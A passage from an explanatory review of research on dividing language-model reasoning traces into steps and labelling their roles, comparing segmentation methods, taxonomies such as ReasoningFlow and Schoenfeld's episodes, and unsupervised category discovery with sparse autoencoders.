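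- **Logical cohesion:** its lines form an unbroken train of reasoning, and a new chunk begins when the focus shifts.
- **Clear transition:** a new phase, such as moving from solving for a variable to verifying the answer, begins a new chunk. So does an explanatory aside.

On these criteria, the base-16 example might have three steps: the first estimate, the check by conversion, and the explanation of the disagreement. Deciding what counts as "one purpose" still takes judgement. Sentence 2 announces the check, so it could belong with the conversion or stand alone as a plan. It would more likely be a separate step under Aichberger and colleagues' instructions.

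To create training examples, Xiong and colleagues generated solutions to 20,000 problems and kept up to four correct ones for each. Llama-3.1-70B made eight attempts to divide each solution into chunks, and they kept only the attempts that reproduced the original text exactly. They then trained the smaller models, which had written the solutions, to produce chunk markers while solving problems.

| Model | Steps at blank lines, before training | Self-marked steps, after training | MATH accuracy before | MATH accuracy after |
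|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.6 | 6.0 | 44.2% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9 | 6.8 | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The training therefore had little effect on accuracy. But the method can only divide new text from the retrained model, not traces that another model has already written. The examples also came only from correct solutions of about 700 tokens. These probably contain little backtracking, so they may not prepare a model to divide a long trace with several failed attempts. Xiong and colleagues did not test the method on reasoning models because of the cost, but they expect it to help there.

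### Altered text and shifting boundaries

A model that copies out a trace may correct a typing error, shorten a repetition or skip a passage. Even a small change matters if the analyst later runs rollouts from the steps, because the prefixes will no longer match what the original model wrote. A program can catch these changes by joining the pieces and comparing them with the original, as Xiong and colleagues did. Discarding the traces that don't match could bias the sample toward shorter ones, since long traces are probably harder to copy exactly.

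*Reasoning Jury* says it uses a punctuation rule instead of a model mainly because a model might alter the text. It also says that boundaries change when the same model divides the same trace again, but gives no figures for how often either problem occurs.

Shifting boundaries can change which step looks important. Suppose one run cuts the base-16 example before sentences 3 and 5, and another cuts it before sentences 2 and 5. In both runs, the value for the answer 19 is 0.30 after sentence 1, 0.75 after sentence 2 and 0.98 after sentence 4. In the first run, the middle step contains only the conversion and raises the value by 0.23. In the second, it also contains the decision to check and raises the value by 0.68. The measured effect of the middle step almost triples, even though the trace and the rollouts are identical.

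Using one saved set of boundaries throughout a study keeps the results consistent, but does not show whether they depend on that set. To find out, the analyst needs to divide at least some traces several times and repeat the analysis. Aichberger and colleagues always take the model's most likely token, which removes the random variation between runs. A different model or prompt could still put the boundaries elsewhere.

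### Compute

Copying a long trace takes a lot of computation. The untrained model in Pardinas and colleagues' study averaged 16,600 output tokens on AIME problems, and GPT-5.4 had to write nearly all of that text again. Their prompt allows it to return only the beginning of a trace if the whole doesn't fit, in which case the analysis would miss the end. With single-token decisions, a model would generate roughly 144 tokens instead of more than 4,200 for the average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' sample. It still has to read the trace, but it can reuse most of that computation from one decision to the next.

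Dividing by meaning can also save compute later. Xiong and colleagues ran 16 rollouts for every step in their training data, and having the model mark its own chunks reduced the number of steps from 5.46 million to 3.46 million. The rollouts for the 7-billion-parameter model still took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs.

### Comparisons with fixed rules

Gwak and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested segmentation methods directly. In one of the clearer tests, Xiong and colleagues trained judges to decide whether a step was correct, using either blank-line steps or self-marked chunks, and tested them on finding the first error in a solution. They also varied the training method and the rule for marking a step as good. One rule required at least one successful rollout after the step, and the other compared the success rate after the step with the rate before it. The scores are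 averages over four problem sets, out of 100.

| Training method | Rule for a good step | Blank-line steps | Self-marked chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | any rollout succeeds | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Supervised | success rate compared | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | any rollout succeeds | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | success rate compared | 31.0 | 36.2 |

The chunks improved results by four to five points with reinforcement learning but made almost no difference with supervised training. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to uninformative steps. The chunks were also longer on average, so the gain may come from their length rather than from each having a single purpose. Randomly merging neighbouring paragraphs to the same average length would distinguish the two explanations.

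*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares a program's step boundaries with GPT-5 Mini's. The program cuts at words such as "Therefore", "However" and "Finally", and merges pieces shorter than 100 characters. On traces from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answering graduate-level science questions, its division matched GPT-5 Mini's 91.5% of the time. The boundary error was within 10% in 86.7% of traces.

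This suggests that a rule that takes little compute can reproduce most of the boundaries a model finds by meaning, at least for one reasoning model on one set of questions. It does not show that either division is correct, because GPT-5 Mini's boundaries are not a verified standard. Measuring how often GPT-5 Mini agrees with itself on a second run would help explain the remaining disagreement. If that figure is also near 91.5%, the rule matches GPT-5 Mini's boundaries about as well as a second run does.

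## Which roles do researchers assign to steps?

Researchers have no standard set of labels for what a step does. The main sets have four to eight labels, and a few studies use more than a dozen. The sets differ partly because researchers built them for different purposes, such as steering a model, explaining why training helps some models more than others, or tracing the effects of errors. As a result, the same sentence can count as a plan in one study and as a check or an expression of doubt in another.

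### From six behaviours to eight functions

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, wanted to control how a model reasons by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each behaviour they looked for a steering vector, a direction in the activations that they could add to make the behaviour more common or subtract to make it rarer. To find the vectors they needed labelled text. They examined 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and settled on six behaviours:

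- Initialization: rephrasing the task and giving first thoughts.
- Deduction: drawing a conclusion from the current approach and assumptions.
- Knowledge augmentation: bringing in outside facts.
- Example testing: trying out an example or scenario to test a hypothesis.
- Uncertainty estimation: stating how sure or unsure the model is.
- Backtracking: abandoning the current approach for another.

They do not present this as a complete taxonomy, and it has no label for planning, so plans get other labels. In one trace, about the chance of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards, the model's outline of its method (count the favourable outcomes, then divide by the total) was labelled deduction. "Let me calculate that:" was labelled initialization, although it comes well into the trace. This probably did little harm to the steering experiments, which left out initialization and deduction because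 ordinary models do about as much of both as reasoning models do.

Bogdan and colleagues instead wanted to know which kinds of sentence affect the answer, so they needed a label for every sentence in a mathematics trace. They built on the six behaviours and ended with eight functions. Judging by the two sets of definitions, they added labels for planning, checking, summarising and stating the answer, dropped example testing, and merged uncertainty and backtracking into one label.

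| Label | What the step does | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | reads or rephrases the problem | "I need to find the area of a circle" | 2.4% |
| Plan generation | states or chooses a plan | "Let me convert it step by step again." | 15.5% |
| Fact retrieval | recalls a fact, formula or problem detail without computing | "I know that 2^18 = 262,144" | 20.1% |
| Active computation | calculates or manipulates expressions | "419,424+6=419,430" | 32.7% |
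| Uncertainty management | expresses confusion, re-evaluates or backtracks | "There's a discrepancy here." | 14.0% |
| Result consolidation | gathers or summarises results | "That's five digits in total." | see below |
| Self checking | verifies earlier steps | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." | see below |
| Final answer emission | states the final answer | "Therefore, the answer is..." | 0.7% |

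Result consolidation and self-checking together make up at most 14.6%. Final answers are rare because a trace needs only one. They make up 0.7% of the approximately 2,880 sentences in the 20 traces, or about 20 sentences.

### Four behaviours that help a model learn

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why reinforcement learning improves some models far more than others. They trained two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

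To explain the gap, they looked for four behaviours that depart from reasoning in a straight line:

- Verification: systematically checking a result ("Let's verify this result by...").
- Backtracking: explicitly revising an approach after finding an error ("This approach won't work because...").
- Subgoal setting: breaking a problem into manageable steps ("To solve this, we first need to...").
- Backward chaining: working back from the desired outcome ("To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by...").

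These are behaviours to count in a solution, and most steps show none of them. There is no label for ordinary calculation, recall or stating the answer.

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. To test whether this caused the gap, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed the behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or overtook Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well if they displayed the behaviours, but solutions of the same length filled with placeholder text did not help. The labels therefore identify behaviours that affect learning, at least in this game.

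When the training examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful behaviours to depend on the task. They also say their list is not exhaustive, and mention that it could also include making analogies and recognising what one already knows.

Their experiment also exposed a weakness in labels that depend on wording. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another, without such remarks, until it reached the target. It was still testing its answers, but a count of verification statements would have fallen.

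### Episodes from human problem solving

In a theory published in 1985, Alan Schoenfeld divided students' work on unfamiliar mathematics problems into six kinds of episode: reading, analysis, planning, implementation, exploration and verification. He analysed hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked, and found that they often failed because they directed their efforts badly, even when they had the necessary knowledge. Many read the problem and began exploring at once, with little analysis or planning.

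Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, applied these episodes to DeepSeek-R1 to test whether a theory of human problem solving also applies to a machine. They considered several other theories, including George Pólya's four phases (understand, plan, carry out, look back), which were meant as advice to students and are too broad for labelling individual sentences. They rejected Bloom's taxonomy because it classifies educational goals and does not capture the back and forth of solving a problem. A scheme from August 2026 is nonetheless based on Bloom's taxonomy, whose revised levels are, in order, remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating.

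Li and colleagues labelled sentences with Schoenfeld's six episodes and a seventh, Monitor.

| Label | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | repeats the question, without inference | "The question asks..." |
| Analyze | recalls theory, introduces symbols or draws a confident inference | "According to the Pythagorean theorem..." |
| Plan | announces the next step | "Next, we will differentiate both sides" |
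| Implement | carries out a plan, usually by calculating | "Substituting x=3 into the equation..." |
| Explore | suggests an idea without committing to it | "Maybe we can try..." |
| Verify | judges whether a result or method is right | "Let me double-check my calculations" |
| Monitor | briefly hesitates or marks a transition | "But wait, hold on." |

Annotators also labelled each paragraph as General (the main attempt), Explore (a search for another approach) or Verify (a check of a result). Every paragraph in a checking routine counts as Verify, even if it contains only algebra. Labelling both sentences and paragraphs solves the common problem of having to choose between two labels that fit. When a model plans how it will check its answer, for example, annotators can label the sentence Plan and the paragraph Verify.

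The dataset consists of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. Two of the researchers tested a draft guidebook on five solutions and revised it, and then three trained annotators labelled the rest. The finished set has 38 solutions, two for each of 19 skills, with 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences.

The guidebook has rules for many borderline sentences. "Let's denote..." is Analyze because it introduces a symbol, although most sentences that open with "Let's" are Plan. A tentative inference that ends in a question mark is Explore, while the same inference stated without doubt is Analyze. Some rules conflict, however. The definition of Analyze excludes concrete calculation, yet the guidebook gives "The slope m1 is (0-1)/(32/7-4)" as an example of Analyze.

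Apart from repeats of the same label, the most likely transitions were from Read to Analyze, from Plan to Implement and from Explore to Analyze. Li and colleagues see this as strong agreement with human behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than that because they did not label any human solutions for comparison and some of the order comes from the definitions. For example, a Plan sentence is defined as one that announces a step that has not yet happened, so Implement will usually follow.

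### The episodes at a larger scale

Several of the same researchers then extended the scheme from one model to 15. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected the models' responses to 100 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. GPT-5 labelled all 410,991 sentences, after the researchers tested it on 7,067 sentences that people had labelled. This version of the scheme, called ThinkARM, adds an eighth label, Answer, for the point where the model commits to a final solution.

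The labels show how a reasoning model's output differs from an ordinary model's. Phi-4, an ordinary model, spent 64% of its tokens on implementation and only 0.2% on exploration. Phi-4-Reasoning spent 38% and 12%. Its responses were more than seven times as long, so it wrote over four times as much implementation even though the share fell. Average verification per response rose from 56 tokens to 887, and average exploration from three to 1,151. The share of tokens spent on planning hardly changed.

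The mix of labels changes during a reasoning model's response. Reading declines quickly, while analysis and planning decline more slowly. Implementation peaks in the middle, and verification rises towards the end. Monitoring is most common at the beginning and the end.

After exploration, correct solutions more often moved on to monitoring or further analysis, while incorrect ones tended to continue calculating or stop too soon. This does not show that monitoring produced the correct answers, since monitoring may be easier on problems the model can solve.

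ThinkARM labels only sentences, which makes it easier to compare many models. But it also means that a calculation in the first attempt and a calculation that checks the answer both count as Implement. ThinkARM labelled 10% of the tokens in DeepSeek-R1's responses as Verify, but the share used for checking was probably higher.

### ReasoningFlow: labelling steps and relations

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) label both the steps and the relations between them. They wanted to tell which earlier steps a conclusion depends on, because a long trace can contain errors that the model later corrects or abandons. The steps are nodes in a graph, and labelled arrows, called edges, run from earlier nodes to later ones. The prompt and any other text the model receives are Context nodes, and there are eight labels for the model's own steps.

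| Node label | What the step does |
|---|---|
| Planning | says what will come next, for one step or for many |
| Fact | gives outside knowledge that does not depend on the problem |
| Reasoning | derives something new from earlier steps |
| Restatement | repeats the problem or an earlier step |
| Assumption | supposes something that may be false, for the sake of argument |
| Example | gives a concrete case of a general idea |
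| Reflection | gives an opinion or feeling about earlier steps |
| Conclusion | gives an intermediate or final answer to the question |

The 14 edge labels fall into four groups:

- Five show where a step's content comes from: *infer* (from a premise to its result), *execute* (from a plan to the step that carries it out), *restate*, *elaborate-fact* and *exemplify*.
- Four usually lead to a plan: *proceed* (from whatever prompted it), *verify* (from the result it will check), *decompose* (from a larger plan) and *backtrack* (from the plan it replaces).
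- Three lead to a reflection and record its attitude: *positive*, *negative* and *uncertain*.
- Two compare claims: *support* and *attack*.

Bogdan and colleagues also had GPT-4o list the earlier sentences that each sentence depends on, but without saying what kind of dependence it was.

Lee and colleagues labelled 31 traces by hand and 1,260 with language models. The larger set contains traces from five models on AIME problems, graduate-level science questions and debate topics such as whether to ban flag burning. Finding the edges between steps takes a lot of computation because any two steps might be related. The program makes a separate request for each step, and the average trace from QwQ-32B on an AIME problem has 456 steps.

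Lee and colleagues used the edges to separate two kinds of checking. Models rechecked a recent intermediate step about 19 times per trace and a complete answer about six times. When a model explicitly corrected a step, 64% of the original steps were right, compared with 84% of the corrected ones. On the mathematics and science questions, 78% of steps that received a positive reflection from the model were correct, compared with 46% of those that received a negative one. A language model judged which steps were correct, so these percentages include its mistakes.

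Most errors had no effect on the answer. About 80% had no path to a final answer in the graph, 6% fed into a correct answer and 14% fed into a wrong one. The 80% figure depends heavily on how well the program finds edges, because an error looks unused if the program misses its link to the answer. Even so, a trace with several wrong steps may still be correct in the steps its answer depends on, and step labels without edges would not show this.

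An edge records how the text reads, which may differ from what influenced the model. Bogdan and colleagues estimated that influence by blocking the model's attention to one step and measuring how the probabilities of later text changed. Lee and colleagues used the same technique on QwQ's AIME traces and tried to predict their edges from the results. This worked no better than linking each step to the few steps just before it.

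An earlier version of the scheme, presented in *REASONINGFLOW* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), had no Conclusion label. It also used the Reasoning label for remarks that a fact does not apply to the problem, whereas the 2026 version labels them Reflection. Shares of Reasoning are therefore not directly comparable between the two versions.

### The base-16 example under each scheme

The table applies the published definitions to the invented seven-sentence example. In the Schoenfeld column, the paragraph label is in brackets.

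| Sentence | Bogdan and colleagues | Gandhi and colleagues | Schoenfeld's episodes | ReasoningFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Each base-16 digit takes four bits, so five digits give 20 bits. | fact retrieval and active computation | none | Implement (General) | Fact, then Conclusion |
| (2) But let me check by converting to decimal. | uncertainty management, self checking or plan generation | verification | Verify (General) | Planning, with a *verify* edge from "20 bits" |
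| (3) 66666 in base 16 is 419,430. | active computation | verification | Implement (Verify) | Reasoning, with an *execute* edge from 2 |
| (4) That lies between 2^18 and 2^19, so 19 bits. | active computation | verification | Implement (Verify) | Reasoning, then Conclusion, with an *attack* edge from "20 bits" |
| (5) Wait, that disagrees with 20. | uncertainty management | backtracking | Verify (Verify) | Reflection, with *uncertain* edges from both answers |
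| (6) The leading 6 is 110, which needs three bits. | fact retrieval | backtracking | Analyze (Verify) | Reasoning, with an *attack* edge from "four bits" |
| (7) The answer is 19. | final answer emission | none | Answer in ThinkARM (Verify) | Conclusion, with a *support* edge from 4 and an *attack* edge from 1 |

Some of these labels are debatable. For example, a reader who thinks the model worked out 110 in sentence 6 could label that sentence active computation. The first paragraph is labeled General because most of it is the first attempt, so the paragraph labels don't show where the check begins.

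### How the labels correspond

No two of these sets match one to one. The next table lists what a step can do and the closest label in each set. A dash means no label fits.

| What the step does | Bogdan and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues | Gandhi and colleagues | Schoenfeld's episodes (sentences) | ReasoningFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | problem setup | initialization | – | Read | Restatement |
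| Commits to a next step | plan generation | – | subgoal setting, if it splits the problem | Plan | Planning |
| Suggests another approach | plan generation or uncertainty management | backtracking | backtracking, if an error prompted it | Explore | Planning with a *backtrack* edge |
| Recalls a fact | fact retrieval | knowledge augmentation | – | Analyze | Fact |
| Calculates or infers | active computation | deduction | – | Implement or Analyze | Reasoning |
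| Tries out a case | – | example testing | – | Explore or Implement | Example or Assumption |
| Works back from the goal | – | – | backward chaining | – | – |
| Announces a check | self checking, plan generation or uncertainty management | – | verification | Verify | Planning with a *verify* edge |
| Expresses doubt | uncertainty management | uncertainty estimation | – | Monitor, Explore or Verify | Reflection |
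| Summarises results | result consolidation | deduction | – | Analyze or Implement | Restatement or Reasoning |
| Gives the answer | final answer emission | deduction | – | Answer (ThinkARM only) | Conclusion |

Calculation and recall are the easiest roles to translate between labeling schemes, although the label "Analyze" covers both recall and inference. Planning, checking and doubt are the hardest, and researchers who study reasoning models most want to compare these three.

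Studies may define similarly named roles differently, which makes their shares hard to compare. Plan generation made up 15.5% of sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, while Plan made up only 4.8% of tokens in ThinkARM's traces from the 32-billion-parameter model in the same series. These figures don't show that the larger model plans less. Part of the gap comes from counting tokens instead of sentences, and the problems also differed. ThinkARM also puts tentative plans under Explore, which made up another 10.9% of tokens.

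### Does backtracking have its own label?

Gandhi and colleagues apply the label "backtracking" only when the model has found an error, whereas Venhoff and colleagues apply it whenever the model changes its approach. *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (ICML 2026) also separates backtracking from uncertainty in its six-state model, whose other states are setup, deduction, new strategies and conclusion.

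Bogdan and colleagues count backtracking as uncertainty management. In the part of the base-16 trace that they print, 13 sentences are labeled uncertainty management. In one of them, "But wait, I should make sure that this is correct", the model starts to recheck its answer of 20 bits. Others, such as "Hmm, let's see" and a remark about not having a calculator, don't change the line of reasoning. An average over the category therefore mixes changes of direction with passing hesitation.

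There is some reason to combine uncertainty and backtracking, since models often express doubt just before they change course. Venhoff and colleagues found that the steering vectors for the two were moderately similar, but still concluded from their steering experiments that the two are different mechanisms. A good test would be to add the backtracking vector and see whether the model expresses doubt as often as before.

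The Schoenfeld scheme has no sentence-level label for backtracking. "But wait, hold on" falls under Monitor, "Maybe there is another way" under Explore, and noticing a contradiction under Verify. An analyst could look for these three labels in sequence, but could not count instances of backtracking from the labels alone.

In ReasoningFlow, backtracking is a relation between two plans. This records what the model gave up, but it also makes the category narrow. The invented example has only one plan, to convert to decimal, so it contains no *backtrack* edge. The model's change from 20 to 19 appears as *attack* edges. Under Gandhi and colleagues' definition, the same change would be backtracking.

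The choice of roles affects how to label the most important sentence in the real base-16 trace, the proposal to convert to decimal ("Alternatively, maybe I can calculate"). GPT-4o labelled it plan generation. But the prompt that Bogdan and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists "proposing alternative plans" under uncertainty management, so uncertainty management would also have been correct. In the Schoenfeld guidebook, "Alternatively, maybe use..." is a sign of Explore. Venhoff and colleagues' definition suggests backtracking. With different roles, the same trace and measurements could therefore support a finding that uncertainty management, exploration or backtracking steps matter most, instead of planning steps.

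### Is "let me check" a plan or a check?

A sentence such as "let me check" could count as planning, because it announces an action, or as verification, because the action is a check. Li and colleagues' guidebook labels "let's double-check" as Verify at the sentence level. Lee and colleagues label it as Planning and use a *verify* edge to show which result the model is about to check.

Bogdan and colleagues' definitions leave room for both readings. In the base-16 trace, GPT-4o gave four sentences of this kind four different labels.

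| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| 4: "Let me check that." | uncertainty management |
| 14: "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." | plan generation |
| 46: "Wait, let me check my calculations again." | self checking |
| 61: "Now, let's check 2^18 is 262,144..." | fact retrieval |

Each label is defensible, since sentence 14 adopts a plan and sentence 61 contains facts. But announcements of checks are spread over half of the labels, which makes them hard to compare with other steps.

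The work that follows the announcement raises a similar problem. From sentence 46 to sentence 62, the model rechecks its conversion to decimal and then to binary. Only the first of these 17 sentences is labelled self checking, and none of the other 73 printed sentences in the trace has that label. Nine of the 17 are labelled active computation because they repeat the arithmetic. Lee and colleagues write that Bogdan and colleagues always label the steps within such a check as self checking, but this trace is a counterexample. A model may therefore check its work often even if few of its sentences are labelled self checking.

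The paragraph labels in the Schoenfeld scheme handle this well, since the repeated arithmetic would be labeled Implement within a paragraph labeled Verify. The edges in ReasoningFlow give the same information in more detail, but take much more work to produce. For Lee and colleagues, separating announcements from calculations also has a practical use. A program that looks for errors can check the calculations and skip announcements such as "let me double-check", which can't be right or wrong.

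### Can a step have several labels?

Many sentences have two roles. One example from Lee and colleagues is "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check," which gives a result and then introduces a check.

They split such a sentence into two steps, one for each role. Venhoff and colleagues also prompt GPT-4o to divide a sentence that contains several behaviours. Each step then has a single label, but the boundaries depend on the taxonomy. With no label for plans or checks, there would be no reason to split the sentence about x. Two studies that split sentences by role could therefore produce different steps as well as different labels.

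The Schoenfeld scheme labels each whole sentence by its main function. Bogdan and colleagues request "one or more labels" in their prompt, but they put each sentence in a single category in their analysis, and the printed trace has one label per sentence. Chen and colleagues keep every label that applies to a paragraph.

Keeping several labels avoids an arbitrary choice but complicates the averages. Suppose sentence 1 of the example has an importance of 0.4 and is labelled as both fact retrieval and active computation. The full 0.4 could count towards each category, or it could be split into 0.2 for each. If only one label is allowed, all 0.4 goes to one category. With 20 traces and some rare categories, a few such decisions could change an average noticeably.

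### Work outside mathematics

Bogdan and colleagues wrote their definitions for mathematics. They define active computation as algebra and calculation, and their prompt describes the labelling model as an expert in how language models solve mathematics problems. Someone studying legal or medical reasoning would have to decide whether weighing two pieces of evidence is active computation, result consolidation or a new role.

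The Schoenfeld labels are less tied to calculation, since the definition of Implement includes writing code and drawing diagrams. But both studies used only mathematics problems, and Schoenfeld's theory came from watching people do mathematics. Gandhi and colleagues leave open which behaviours matter in programming, games and creative writing. Backward chaining is easy to recognise in Countdown because the target is a known number, but an essay question has no such target to work back from.

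Venhoff and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, including verbal logic, lateral thinking, cause and effect, and creative problem solving. One is a riddle about something that has cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and rivers but no water. The model tries a city without residential buildings (example testing), then switches to the possibility that the object only displays cities (backtracking), and eventually reaches the answer, a map. The six behaviours fit this trace fairly well. But the reasoning models' responses averaged only about 28 sentences, so we can learn little from these tasks about how the labels work on long traces.

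ReasoningFlow has the best evidence of working outside mathematics, because Lee and colleagues also applied it to science and debate. The patterns of labels and edges depended more on the subject than on the model. Mathematics traces had long chains of inference, science traces often compared one complete answer with another, and debate traces moved through a list of arguments, one plan after another. The scheme could represent all three, but the 31 traces that people labelled from scratch covered only mathematics, physics and chemistry.

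All of these schemes assume that the model reasons its way to an answer, which makes them harder to apply to agents, which may search files, run a program, read an error message and try again. ReasoningFlow treats tool output as Context, but has no node label for the decision to run the tool or for the command itself. Planning is the closest fit for the decision. A study of agents would probably need a separate label for actions that affect the world outside the trace, since deleting a file is very different from planning to delete it.

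## Can the roles be discovered from data?

People can write the labels themselves, based on reading traces or on a theory of problem solving. Alternatively, a program can group similar steps, and people can then work out what the steps in each group have in common. Researchers call such methods unsupervised because nobody specifies the groups in advance. Two recent methods differ mainly in that one groups sentences by a model's internal activations and the other by the sentences' opening words.

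### Grouping sentences by activations

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, wanted to know what reasoning training adds to an ordinary model. They had earlier drawn up six behaviours by hand, but now considered such lists subjective and likely to miss patterns. In the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they find categories in five steps:

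1. Collect a reasoning model's traces on 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark that covers many subjects, including law, medicine and physics.
2. Cut the traces at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, which gives 430,122 sentences.
3. Choose one layer of the model, take the list of numbers it produces at each token, and average these lists over each sentence.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to sort the averaged lists into categories.
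5. Have a language model name each category.

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a sentence's list x into n scores, one per category, and sets all but the k largest to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the scores that remain:

z = TopK(E(x − a))

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are tables of learned weights, and a and b are learned offsets. Training adjusts them to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂. Suppose there are five categories and k is 3, the value that Venhoff and colleagues used. If "Wait, that disagrees with 20" scores 0.3, 2.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6, the encoder keeps 2.1, 0.9 and 0.6. The sentence belongs to the second category, which has the highest score.

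Sparse autoencoders usually have many more categories than x has numbers. Venhoff and colleagues allowed only 5 to 50 categories, although x has 1,536 numbers even in a small model. With so few categories, the autoencoder can rebuild the sentences well only if each category captures a way in which many sentences differ.

For each category, OpenAI's o4-mini read its 100 highest-scoring sentences and 100 random ones from the same category. It then wrote a title and a short description of what the category includes and excludes.

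### How many categories?

Venhoff and colleagues tested six layers of each model with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 categories. They rated each set by the average of three scores, all based on the answers of a judge, the language model GPT-4.1-mini:

- Consistency: The judge reads a category's description and decides which of a mix of sentences belong to it. The score is the average F1 over all categories, where F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Precision, P, is the share of accepted sentences that do belong, and recall, R, is the share of the category's sentences that the judge accepted.
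- Completeness: The judge rates from 0 to 10 how well a sentence fits its category. The score is the average rating divided by 10.
- Independence: The judge rates from 0 to 10 how similar each pair of categories is. The score is the share of pairs rated below 5.

Suppose the judge sees ten sentences from a category and ten from outside it, and accepts nine from the category and six from outside. Precision is 9/15, or 0.60, recall is 0.90, and F1 is 0.72.

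The combined score levelled off at 10 to 20 categories. Larger sets also tended to score well, so this range may not reflect how many distinct kinds of reasoning there are. Venhoff and colleagues chose sets of 5, 10 or 15 categories for nine reasoning models.

The scores also hardly penalise some faults. The ten categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, include both "Performing Calculation Steps" and "Calculation Steps". Ten categories make 45 pairs, so one duplicate lowers independence by about 0.02 and the combined score by less than 0.01. Completeness is an average rating, so it barely falls if 1% of sentences change the approach and no category fits them, even though those sentences may matter most to the answer.

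Venhoff and colleagues compared the judges with human annotators. Overall agreement on the three scores was only 0.45 to 0.52, measured by correlation or by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect and 0 is chance level). For clearly defined categories, agreement rose to a kappa of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.92. The judges' scores can therefore probably distinguish a good set of categories from a poor one, but a small difference in scores between sets of 10 and 15 categories may be within the judges' error.

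Venhoff and colleagues also checked the category names by having an annotator title 15 categories from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B without seeing the titles o4-mini had written. Eight titles matched fully, six partly and one not at all. In the partial matches, the annotator tended to name the subject matter, as in "Calculate physical properties", where o4-mini had written "Applying Known Formulas". The researchers take this as a sign that o4-mini captured the deeper function. But the prompt asked o4-mini for a cognitive function, so the model would probably have given one even for sentences that shared only a topic.

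Finally, they retrained this 15-category autoencoder from different random starting points, and 93.3% of its features matched across runs. This suggests that the categories are not an accident of one run, but the strength of this evidence depends on how similar two features had to be to count as a match. Venhoff and colleagues report that the decoder's directions for different categories were nearly parallel, so a match between runs is informative only if the matched features are more similar than different categories within a run. Both checks also used 15 categories, while the published set for this model has ten.

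### What the categories contain

The smallest set is for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model whose sentences Bogdan and colleagues sorted into eight functions. It has five categories: numeric computation, conditional reasoning, problem restatement, recall of domain knowledge, and "Metacognitive Markers". The last covers brief remarks such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let me break this down step by step", so it mixes hesitation with announcements of what comes next. The method hardly separates planning, checking and doubt for this model. Conditional reasoning is described as including sentences with "Maybe" and "Alternatively", so the most important sentence in the real base-16 trace, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate", would probably go there.

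Some categories reflect a step's topic more than its role. Seven of the nine sets have at least one category for legal reasoning, such as "Stating Legal Rules", because MMLU-Pro includes law questions. Almost no steps in a mathematics trace would fit those categories. One possible remedy is to represent each step relative to the text before it, as in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), so that a topic shared with earlier steps counts for less.

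The method can also reveal behaviour that a hand-made list would be unlikely to include. The set for QwQ-32B has the category "Speculating answer choices", in which the model treats options as missing from a multiple-choice question and guesses what they are. The pattern is real, but it probably reflects how the questions were presented more than reasoning in general.

Comparing models is difficult because each has its own categories. None of the four category sets for Open-Reasoner-Zero models includes checking earlier work or backtracking, while all four for the distilled DeepSeek models include checking or hesitation. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models may check less, or their checks may fall under broader categories. A fixed taxonomy would make it possible to count checks in both groups.

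The best evidence that the categories are meaningful comes from a steering experiment. Venhoff and colleagues learned one steering vector per category and added the vectors to an ordinary model as it wrote, choosing each category from the activations of the matching reasoning model. For the two Open-Reasoner-Zero models, this closed about 77% of the accuracy gap between the ordinary and reasoning models. Randomly chosen categories closed only 20% to 28%, so the categories separate kinds of text that affect performance. However, an earlier version of the paper notes that hand-made labels would probably have worked about as well for this purpose.

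### Grouping steps by their first three words

Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, used only the text of the traces. (Daniel Lee, the first author, is not the Jinu Lee who led the work on ReasoningFlow.) They collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. Their program takes the first three words of every sentence, ignoring numbers and symbols, and keeps an opening if it passes three filters:

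- It occurs in at least 100 traces.
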